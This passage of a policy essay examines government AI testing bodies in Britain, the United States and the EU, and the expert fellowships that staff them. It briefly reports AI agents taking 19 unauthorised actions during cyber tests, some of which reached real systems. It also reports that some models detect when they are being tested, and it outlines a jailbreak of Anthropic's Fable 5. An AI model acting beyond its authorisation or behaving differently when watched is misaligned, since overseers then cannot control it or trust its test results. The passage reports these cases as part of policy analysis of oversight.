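5. They reported to Anthropic and to their own governments. The public saw the results on 19 November, four weeks after the release.
6. Anthropic alone decided what to do. The institute sets no pass mark and does not certify any model as safe. After a test, a company may fix the problem, delay the release, publish the findings or ignore them.

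Companies have often chosen to fix the weaknesses that the institute found. In autumn 2025 OpenAI said that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some had led to engineering changes. Anthropic said that one of the institute's discoveries had led it to restructure its safeguards. Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that this work was voluntary and that developers gave the testers deep access to their systems. Most of what outsiders know about these fixes comes from the companies, which have little reason to disclose warnings they ignored.

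A team with a few weeks to test a model also cannot try everything that millions of users will. Some recent models detect that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

### Three findings and an accident

The institute's cyber tests have become much harder since 2024. For one, its researchers built an imitation company network that an attacker can take over only by completing 32 steps in order, such as stealing a password on one machine and using it to enter another. They gave models from different years the same limit of 10 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes). OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview, with a higher limit, became the first model to finish the whole attack, in three of ten attempts.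 Nobody was defending the imitation network, so the result does not show that the model could take over a well-guarded one.

A second kind of cyber test rates tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, then finds the longest ones that a model can complete reliably. In December 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026 it had revised the figure to five months, counting from late 2024, and the newest models were well ahead of even that trend, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*).

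The AI Security Institute compared the cyber skills of two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those of closed models, which companies run on their own computers. The open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the new gap holds, a company's safeguards on a closed model protect the rest of the world for about half a year before similar hacking skills are free to download. Opponents and supporters of California's SB 1047 had argued over the same problem with much less evidence.

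The institute has also studied political persuasion by AI models. In an experiment published in *Science* in December 2025, nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked with 19 models about 707 political issues, and the researchers measured how much each conversation changed their opinions. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, while tailoring its arguments to the individual made little difference. The more persuasive versions also tended to get more facts wrong.

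The persuasion study and the test of open models, which are among the institute's most useful results, did not require early access or any company's cooperation.

The institute had an accident of its own despite its expertise. In late July 2026 it ran cyber tests on agents powered by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with internet access and reduced safeguards. Across 122 runs it recorded 19 unauthorised actions, and some agents reached real systems, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. The institute found no resulting harm. The companies had made similar mistakes that summer, which suggests that knowing the technology well is not enough to contain it.

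### Seventeen days without new models

In early September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this had never happened before with an Anthropic model. On 24 September Politico reported a likely reason, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American officials had tested them.

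*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed it the next day. A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners saw the models, and that this was the policy "because they're American companies". OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment.

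On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had changed its mind and companies could again give Britain early access (carried in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The real gap was probably longer, since Anthropic had held back Mythos 5.1 more than two weeks before the first report.

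During those weeks the institute had the same staff, money and computers as before. It simply had nothing new from the two companies to examine. Until then, most people had described its access as depending on the companies' consent, but it also depended on Washington's. There had been a warning in June, when the American government ordered Anthropic to keep its newest models from foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by suspending access for every customer, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts. (RUSI is a British defence and security think tank.)

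### Should access be a legal right?

The House of Commons committee that covers business and science took up the question that autumn. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, MPs praised the institute's work as "invaluable" and listed ten gaps in the law around it. Three concern the institute's work directly:

- Nobody in government has a legal right to examine a model.
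- No independent body has to check a company's safety claims.
- Nobody has the power to restrict or stop a release.

Britain also has not defined which risks are acceptable, and it does not require companies to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model or to report incidents afterwards. The committee found too few controls on models that companies use internally or release irreversibly, and inadequate rules on compensation and whistleblowers.

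It pointed out that when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe, the company's view currently prevails. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* similarly complains that the institute can advise a developer to reduce a risk but cannot make it do so. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to turn the institute into a regulator and says ministers have already promised to put it on a statutory footing. An earlier paper, the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, described a frontier AI bill that the government was then drafting, but by November 2026 Britain still had no such law.

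Narayan has defended the voluntary system without ruling out legislation. In a letter to the committee's chair, he wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026), but he did not commit to any of them.

The case for consent is better than that letter makes it sound. A law can force a company to hand over a model, but the most valuable help also includes engineers explaining how their filters work, supplying versions with the safeguards removed and answering questions at short notice. Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson argued in 2004 that officials learn most through such informal contact, and a company that expects a fine is likely to send lawyers. An institute without legal powers can also change its tests every month without waiting for Parliament. Companies have a legitimate worry about security too, because every outsider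 with deep access gives someone another way to steal a model. RUSI's *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026) maps how this could happen.

I find one part of this argument unconvincing. Strong legal powers need not prevent informal contact, because medicines regulators have such powers and still hold long, frank discussions with drug companies.

Testing by consent also gives the institute a reason to be polite to companies, because it relies on their goodwill. Its first results, published in May 2024, identified the five tested models only by colour, so readers learned that all five were easy to jailbreak but not which companies had made them. The institute has since published results on named models, so the problem may have eased.

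In an October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared the institute with the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, he said, but the state could not enforce them until it appointed inspectors, at first only four. The inspectorate is a good example of why laws need expert staff, but the 1833 act also let the inspectors enter mills, make rules and impose fines. The institute has plenty of experts but no right of entry.

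A British law would not have fully solved the problem in September. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so the condition would not have applied. The committee noted that most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China, beyond Britain's reach. If the White House had issued an order instead of a request, a company with duties in both countries would probably have obeyed Washington. Two academics at the University of Surrey propose that governments negotiate guarantees of access, which would suit the September case better than a statute. A statute would be more useful against a company that simply decided to stop cooperating, and the institute could rely on it when its findings were unwelcome.

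### What ministers can do now

In September 2026 Narayan could give Parliament the government's own measurements of how quickly AI's hacking ability was improving, whereas before 2023 a minister would have had to quote the companies. The institute, a public body that sells no competing product, also gives companies detailed reports of flaws, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. They add that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help, and that several use Inspect, the institute's free testing software.

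Ministers can also get frank warnings from their own staff. On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that companies were using AI to build their next models, which seemed to be speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quoted their statement that current safety techniques had "significant limitations". They knew of no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

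Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day. He then said that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times attributed that phrase to the institute, but the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) shows that it was the prime minister's own. His remark and the newspaper's report of it left out the directors' caution that how far the process would go was highly uncertain, although Burnham had quoted that caution accurately a moment earlier and published the full letter that afternoon.

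Burnham told the MPs that he had also been talking to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some of them were worried too. But a company that calls for regulation may hope to burden its rivals, and a minister who hears only from companies has no good way to tell whether it does. The directors' letter gave him a second opinion from people who had tested the models.

Burnham set out four principles for an international agreement: human control, transparency, independent verification and the use of AI for good. He said transparency means that developers report incidents rapidly, and verification means that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. No British law yet requires either. California has no testing body comparable to the AI Security Institute, but SB 53 already allows it to demand the incident reports that Burnham was asking for.

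## The American testing centre and the European AI Office, 2023 to 2026

The United States and Britain announced testing bodies for AI models in the same week of November 2023, but the American one got far less money and no more legal power. The European Union began with a law that lets officials examine a model, fine its maker and take the model off the market, and then had to find people able to enforce it.

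### Three names in three years

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and the Commerce Department then set up the U.S. AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's scientists develop measurements and technical standards and do not regulate. That suited the institute's first job, working out how to test a model, but it meant that every test needed a company's consent.

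Anthropic and OpenAI gave that consent in August 2024, in agreements that would give the institute access to their major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. That autumn, the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and in June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026, after Trump told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

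The centre kept testing under each name, but its remit changed. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and compares American models with those of rival countries. It must also help to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", so it has to defend American developers abroad while judging their models impartially.

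### What the centre tests and what it publishes

In May 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give the centre models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what a model could do for someone who got past them. Specialists from other agencies can take part and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, both of which may be needed for tests on nerve agents or nuclear weapons.

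The public can read only some of the results. Several of the fullest reports cover Chinese models that anyone can download, so testing them needs no company's permission. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (November 2025) found that the model was then the most capable from any Chinese developer but trailed the leading American ones. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model, released in June 2026, about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from December 2025, and about as capable in cyber skills as an Anthropic model from February 2026. That four-month lag in cyber skills fits the British institute's estimate.

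The American assessment also found that GLM-5.2 would help develop cyberattacks, and that its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. The model resisted jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models, though people who run a downloaded copy can get round its safeguards.

*Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report in June 2026 that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. The GLM-5.2 assessment still appeared on 17 July. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. Either the halt came later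 than the first report suggested, or the administration made an exception for a Chinese model.

There is a decent argument for some secrecy, since a report that explains exactly how a model broke into a network could help criminals do the same. That justifies withholding the method but not the overall finding, and the British institute has continued to publish findings on named models. Without publication, Congress and the states have to take the word of the companies or the White House on what American models can do.

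The centre's budget is about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's. Even OpenAI, whose models it tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The centre does more with its budget by working with companies. In October 2026 Scale AI, which builds tests and training data for AI developers, released DualChem, the first test from its partnership with the centre. It contains 600 chemistry questions that have both harmless and dangerous uses. The roughly 30 models Scale tested answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 percent, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous usually answered it anyway.

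The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train their models on them. Both decisions were sensible. But Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought a 49 percent stake in Scale in 2025, so a firm partly owned by a developer now helps the government write tests for developers. The stake carries no votes, but a better-funded centre could avoid such a connection.

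### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre, but he was gone within days. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Washington Post reported that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gave a milder version, in which the department picked someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining.

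Anthropic had fallen out with the administration earlier in the year, after refusing to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. If the Post's account is right, the White House turned someone away because he had worked at Anthropic, even though he had exactly the knowledge that officials supposedly lack. A conflict of interest was a fair concern, since the centre tests Anthropic's models, but Britain took a similar risk when it hired from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

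The replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and then been a vice-president at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. Fall resigned in July after three months, Axios reported in *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head, and the centre still had no permanent head in November.

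Meanwhile, the White House sought more direct oversight of the centre. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan, first reported by The Information, to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally.

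Critics fear that the White House could politicise the centre's work, and that officials might change or suppress its findings to please the technology industry. Others reply that being near the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. Britain's example gives this reply some support, since the prime minister passed his testers' warnings on to MPs within a day.

The centre was never very independent, though, since it belonged to a department whose head the president can dismiss at will. The two former officials spoke anonymously, and neither they nor the critics pointed to a finding that anyone had changed. I think the end of publication matters more than the new reporting line. Outsiders can trust a testing body that works close to the president if they can read its findings, but they can't tell if someone has softened an unpublished report.

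### The order to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Government testers had examined it beforehand, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick that required a licence before any foreign national, even one living in the United States or working for Anthropic, could use either model. The company could not separate American users from foreign ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody.

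Lutnick used export controls, which restrict sales of sensitive goods and technology abroad. American law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. He acted through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that tells one company it needs a licence. The Commerce Department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found the breadth of this one unprecedented.

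The legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the technology behind it, was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests they did not already cover it. A legal software company that used Fable 5 and had staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

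#### What technical reasons did the government give?

The US government published no details of its security concern when it acted. Its letter was private, and Anthropic (2026) complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the letter gave none either. Reuters later saw a copy, in which Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models.

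That reason does not explain the order's scope very well, since a rule aimed at Chinese and Russian intelligence need not have cut off Canadian customers or Anthropic's own engineers. Officials could have defended a worldwide rule by arguing that a spy can open an account through another country, and that a company selling remote access can't be sure who is using it. That argument is respectable, but they did not make it in public.

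Anthropic supplied most of the technical detail. It understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak that consisted mostly of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said that the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known weaknesses, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It also said that no model maker could promise perfect resistance to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

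This specific technical objection could have been tested by running the same request on both models. But the government had given Anthropic only spoken evidence, and outsiders had no official account to compare with the company's. Anthropic was losing sales and had reason to play the problem down. The report behind the order also came from an interested party, as it was by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic but also sells its own AI models.

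In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his own bureau had done the analysis, he said this work belonged elsewhere in the department and named the testing centre. He also said no other department had reviewed the order, because this kind of letter did not require a review. So the government had a technical body that could have justified the decision, and may well have contributed to it, but the public did not see its analysis.

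#### How the dispute ended

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, which referred to "significant progress" and said that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards for releases. He withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reproduces his public post, which referred to the "diversion risks now presented" by the models but did not explain what had changed.

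The explanation again came from Anthropic, which said in *Redeploying Fable 5* that it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Anthropic admitted that the filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The public learned the centre's verdict from Anthropic, which said that the centre's researchers had tested the new safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong".

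Customers got a slightly more restrictive product, and Anthropic promised the government that it would look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on later releases. It is still unclear whether the original technique was dangerous enough to justify switching off a product with hundreds of millions of users. The centre's staff probably know, but they have not told anyone outside the centre.

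### A voluntary framework with a threat behind it

On 2 June, a week before Fable 5 came out, Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It provides for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", which would include companies running critical infrastructure. Models qualify based on a classified test of their hacking ability.

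The centre did not get the leading role. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* notes that the order split the testing among several security bodies, including the NSA and CISA, reportedly because officials wanted national security work to stay with the traditional agencies. Those agencies understand hacking, but the centre had by then spent nearly two years learning to test AI models, and it can do at least some of its work in the open.

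The director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake, and that the government has set no public criteria for trusted partners. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as those at MITRE and MIT, check the tests, and that NIST publish the criteria. These centres take no money from AI developers, so they have no stake in whether a model passes. But most depend on the Defense Department, which also contains the NSA, so they would be a better check on the companies than on the government.

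The order expressly creates no licensing system, and Just Security argues that the president could not have created one without a statute. In practice, companies had reason to doubt that they could refuse. On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners the government had vetted. The company said it did not want this to become normal, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the order.

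Critics on both sides of American politics have described this in similar terms. The Foundation for American Innovation generally favours lighter regulation, and a contributor to its *What Should Be Done* (2026) called this a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework voluntary "in name only" and reported that the administration had finished it in August but declined to publish it.

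Businesses opposed California's SB 1047 as uncertain and badly informed, but they could read the bill, write to its author and get the text changed. Under the federal arrangement, a company may not know which ability will trigger a restriction until it receives a letter. Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts".

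### The European AI Office

The European Commission created the AI Office in early 2024, inside its digital department, to help carry out the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. National authorities supervise most AI products under the Act, but the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has sole charge of general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude.

Companies that sell such models in the EU have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025. All must document how a model works, have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open models. If a model poses "systemic risk", the developer must also test it, reduce serious dangers, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The law presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the Californian threshold.

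The drafters seem to have expected that threshold to become outdated. The Commission can change it without new legislation, and can designate a model below it that is as capable as those above it. DeepSeek's January 2025 model, which exposed the weakness of California's threshold, was probably below the European one too, but the Commission could have designated it without an amendment.

For a year the office could do little if a company ignored these duties. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and a case could go like this:

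1. The office talks to the company about its own tests and safeguards.
2. It demands documents and information. A company that gives false answers risks a fine.
3. If the documents are not enough, or the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code, and must state its reasons to the company.
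4. It can tell the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. The Commission can fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion, far above the limit in California's SB 53.

Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from about a thousand participants. Yoshua Bengio helped lead the work on safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, which are legal objections that drafting by experts does not settle.

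#### Finding the people

The Commission planned for about 140 staff when it organised the office in 2024, and it reported more than 125 the following year. These totals are a poor measure of the office's ability to test models because they include lawyers, economists and administrators, as well as people who fund research and promote European AI. Only one of the original five units dealt with AI safety.

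The European AI Office has found hiring harder than Britain's institute did. It recruited many of its technical specialists as EU contract staff, on pay well below the top of the British institute's scale. EU rules normally restrict such jobs to citizens of member states, which excludes most of the researchers in London and San Francisco, where much of the relevant experience is. EU recruitment is also slow, and good engineers may take other jobs before the paperwork is complete.

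The office has responded partly by buying expertise. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical work, including ways to test whether models could help with weapons or cyberattacks, or lead to a loss of human control. That sum is nearly equal to the American centre's annual budget. Hiring contractors may be the quickest way to get good tests, but the office still needs people who can tell whether a contractor's test is any good.

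#### The scientific panel

The Act also provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, who must have no ties to AI developers. The Commission called for applicants in June 2025. The panel advises the office on which models pose systemic risk and on how to test them. It can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete danger across the EU, and can ask the Commission to demand information from a company.

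Few expert panels get a formal way to start an investigation. The National Research Council's panel on encryption and the group that Governor Newsom appointed in California could only write reports. But the Commission may decide not to act on an alert, and the European panel's part-time members will usually know less about a new model than the people who built it. The rule against ties to industry protects the panel's credibility but makes this knowledge gap harder to close, because much of the work on frontier AI takes place inside companies.

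#### Four months of powers

The AI Office's enforcement powers were only four months old at the beginning of December 2026, too new to judge by their results. The Commission's record with the Digital Services Act suggests that enforcement will be slow. That law began to bind the largest platforms in August 2023, and the Commission issued its first fine under it, against X, in December 2025. In January 2026, when the AI Office's powers were still months away, the Commission used the same law to investigate X over sexualised images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot.

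The American government has openly shown its dislike of European technology rules. *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, recounts that many observers saw American pressure behind the Commission's announcement in autumn 2025 that it would revise the AI Act. In the article, the legal scholars Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser argue that regulators should expect to change rules as they learn. I agree, but changing a rule because a trading partner objects is not an example of that. The proposal mainly delayed the rules on high-risk uses of AI. It did not postpone the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, and would have widened its role in supervising products built on them.

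### What each body lacks

The American centre has the better technical record. It has tested dozens of models, several of them before release, and can draw on experts in weapons and codebreaking. The Commission has no intelligence agency or weapons laboratory, so the AI Office would have to rely on national governments for the most sensitive tests, and those governments guard their weapons and codebreaking knowledge closely.

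The European office has the legal power that the centre lacks, and its procedure is much easier to predict than a letter from the commerce secretary. A developer can read in advance which models the rules cover, what officials may ask for and how large the fine could be, and can challenge a decision in the EU's courts. But the office's power applies only in the European market. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, European customers lost it too, and no provision of the AI Act would have helped them. Britain had the same problem in September, when the White House kept new models from the British institute.

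Neither body is independent of politicians. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which also wants to attract AI investment and must negotiate trade with the United States. The Office's safeguards are the scientific panel and the duty to give a company reasons for its decisions, though the public may not see those reasons. The American centre has no equivalent of the panel, and it lost its main way of showing that its findings are its own when it stopped publishing.

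The European procedure might also have been too slow for the June emergency. Officials had a report of a jailbreak in a model already on sale, and every day mattered if the danger was real. Requests for documents, an evaluation and a hearing for the company would have taken weeks at least. A government that wants to act within hours needs the power to stop a release temporarily, staff who can test the claim that weekend, and an obligation to publish what they find. In June the United States had the staff and a power of doubtful legality, but no obligation to publish.

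## Secondments, fellowships and private auditors

A government that cannot hire enough experts can borrow them from a university, accept them from a foundation that pays their salaries, or require companies to hire private auditors. Each option is cheaper than building a testing institute, but it leaves the experts with an outside employer, funder or customer. Opponents of oversight can then object to who the officials work for instead of claiming that they know nothing.

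### Borrowed scientists

Congress passed the Intergovernmental Personnel Act in 1970 mainly to strengthen state and local governments by letting them exchange staff with federal agencies. GAO's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970* (1989) counted 3,996 agreements between 1984 and 1988 and concluded that this was no longer the program's emphasis. The four agencies reviewed in GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) used the Act to bring in leading scientists and professors, including one who managed AI research at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

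OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, the guidance from the Office of Personnel Management, explains how an assignment works:

1. The agency signs a written agreement with the person's employer. That employer can be a state, local or tribal government, a university, a federally funded research centre or an approved non-profit organisation, but not an ordinary company.
2. The assignment lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it for two more.
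3. The two organisations negotiate who pays. The agency may cover all, some or none of the cost, and the side that benefits more should pay more.
4. The person usually stays on the home employer's payroll while doing the agency's work. If they lose the job at home, the assignment ends immediately.
5. Federal conflict-of-interest law applies to them as it does to a permanent official. They commit a crime if they take part in a matter in which they, their close family or their home employer has a financial interest.

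A borrowed expert has two bosses, one who directs the work and one who controls the job they will go back to. The law keeps them out of decisions that affect their home employer, but this works only if somebody notices the conflict.

At the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, academics on loan made up about 30 percent of the programme officers who decide on grants. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Opportunities to Strengthen Controls over Rotator Conflicts of Interest* (2015) describes one who arrived in March 2012. She recommended funding a project although she had written a letter supporting it while at her university and had recently worked with its leader. She put off the ethics course for nine months and then took a less detailed online version. She filed her financial disclosure form many months late and left it blank.

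When the foundation's ethics official objected, managers asked the officer's supervisor, who had defended her, to arrange an independent review. They agreed that the reviewer did not need to know about her affiliation. The reviewer worked out the connection anyway and said he was worried about bias. The supervisor kept this from his managers, later lied to investigators, and retired after the foundation proposed to dismiss him. The inspector general did not know how common such lapses were. After a wider audit, the NSF Office of Inspector General's *NSF Controls to Mitigate IPA Conflicts of Interest* (2017), the foundation decided that it needed no new controls because borrowed staff were very unlikely to get access to their own proposals.

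Staff at the Department of Housing and Urban Development misused the programme in another way, altering standard documents and using the agreements to get around other hiring rules, according to the HUD Office of Inspector General's *HUD Did Not Effectively Negotiate, Execute, or Manage Its Agreements*.

Agencies also borrow too few people under the Act to fill a serious gap in technical capacity. At each of the four agencies GAO studied in 2022, fewer than 100 outsiders a year began an assignment, less than 1 percent of the civilian workforce. Officials liked the speed, partly because they could recruit people they already knew without advertising. OPM lacked complete data on who was using the programme and rejected GAO's recommendation to collect them. For frontier AI, the more basic limit is that companies, which hold much of the knowledge, cannot take part.

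### Fellows in congressional offices

TechCongress, a non-profit founded in 2015, recruits people with technical experience and pays them to work for members and committees of Congress for a year, at no charge to Congress. By June 2026 it had placed nearly 140 people, including 15 in January 2026, according to Khan (2026), in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*. It originally looked for people with science or engineering backgrounds, but has since also taken journalists, economists and public health researchers.

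TechCongress says equal numbers of its fellows go to Democratic and Republican offices. According to its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025), 35 of the first 130 had become full-time congressional staff by December 2025. One of them, Connor Sandagata, became a policy adviser on AI and export controls to Cynthia Lummis, a Republican senator. That is a decent result for a scheme that costs Congress very little, though the count does not show what the fellows changed.

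TechCongress takes no money from companies and says that no funder provides more than 20 percent of its budget. Its funders include the Knight Foundation, which gave $3.25 million in two grants, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Building 21st Century Government with Technology Talent* (2021), and the Packard Foundation, which gave $900,000 (Packard Foundation's *TechCongress Foundation*). The ban on corporate money does not exclude people who made their fortunes in technology. Some of the first money came from Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, according to InfluenceWatch's *TechCongress Foundation*, a critical profile.

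#### The dispute over Horizon

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which began in 2022, focuses on AI and biotechnology. It pays its fellows for one or two years while they work in federal agencies, congressional offices or think tanks, according to a 2026 Horizon advertisement. Its funding is much more concentrated than TechCongress's. The largest grant that Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists is $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The two fellowships are not entirely separate, since Horizon has granted TechCongress $240,000, according to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*.

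In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" Horizon and was paying fellows in key Senate offices. Moskovitz and Tuna are the main funders of Open Philanthropy, which has since been renamed Coefficient Giving. Fortune (2023) reported more than a dozen fellows across Congress, agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term dangers from AI and away from rules that would restrict companies immediately. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* noted that Open Philanthropy had been an early backer of OpenAI. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic.

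Tim Stretton of the watchdog group POGO called the arrangement "a conflict of interest" and said the AI industry was putting its own staffers into Congress. Horizon replied that it did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their views, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon also says it takes no corporate or government money (fundsforNGOs).

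Stretton's description was inaccurate, since a foundation paid the fellows and no AI company employed them. But Horizon's answer does not settle the matter, because a fellowship known for its interest in catastrophic risk will attract applicants who share that interest, whether or not anybody screens them. An understaffed office will find it hard to turn down a free expert, who will bring their own sense of what is urgent.

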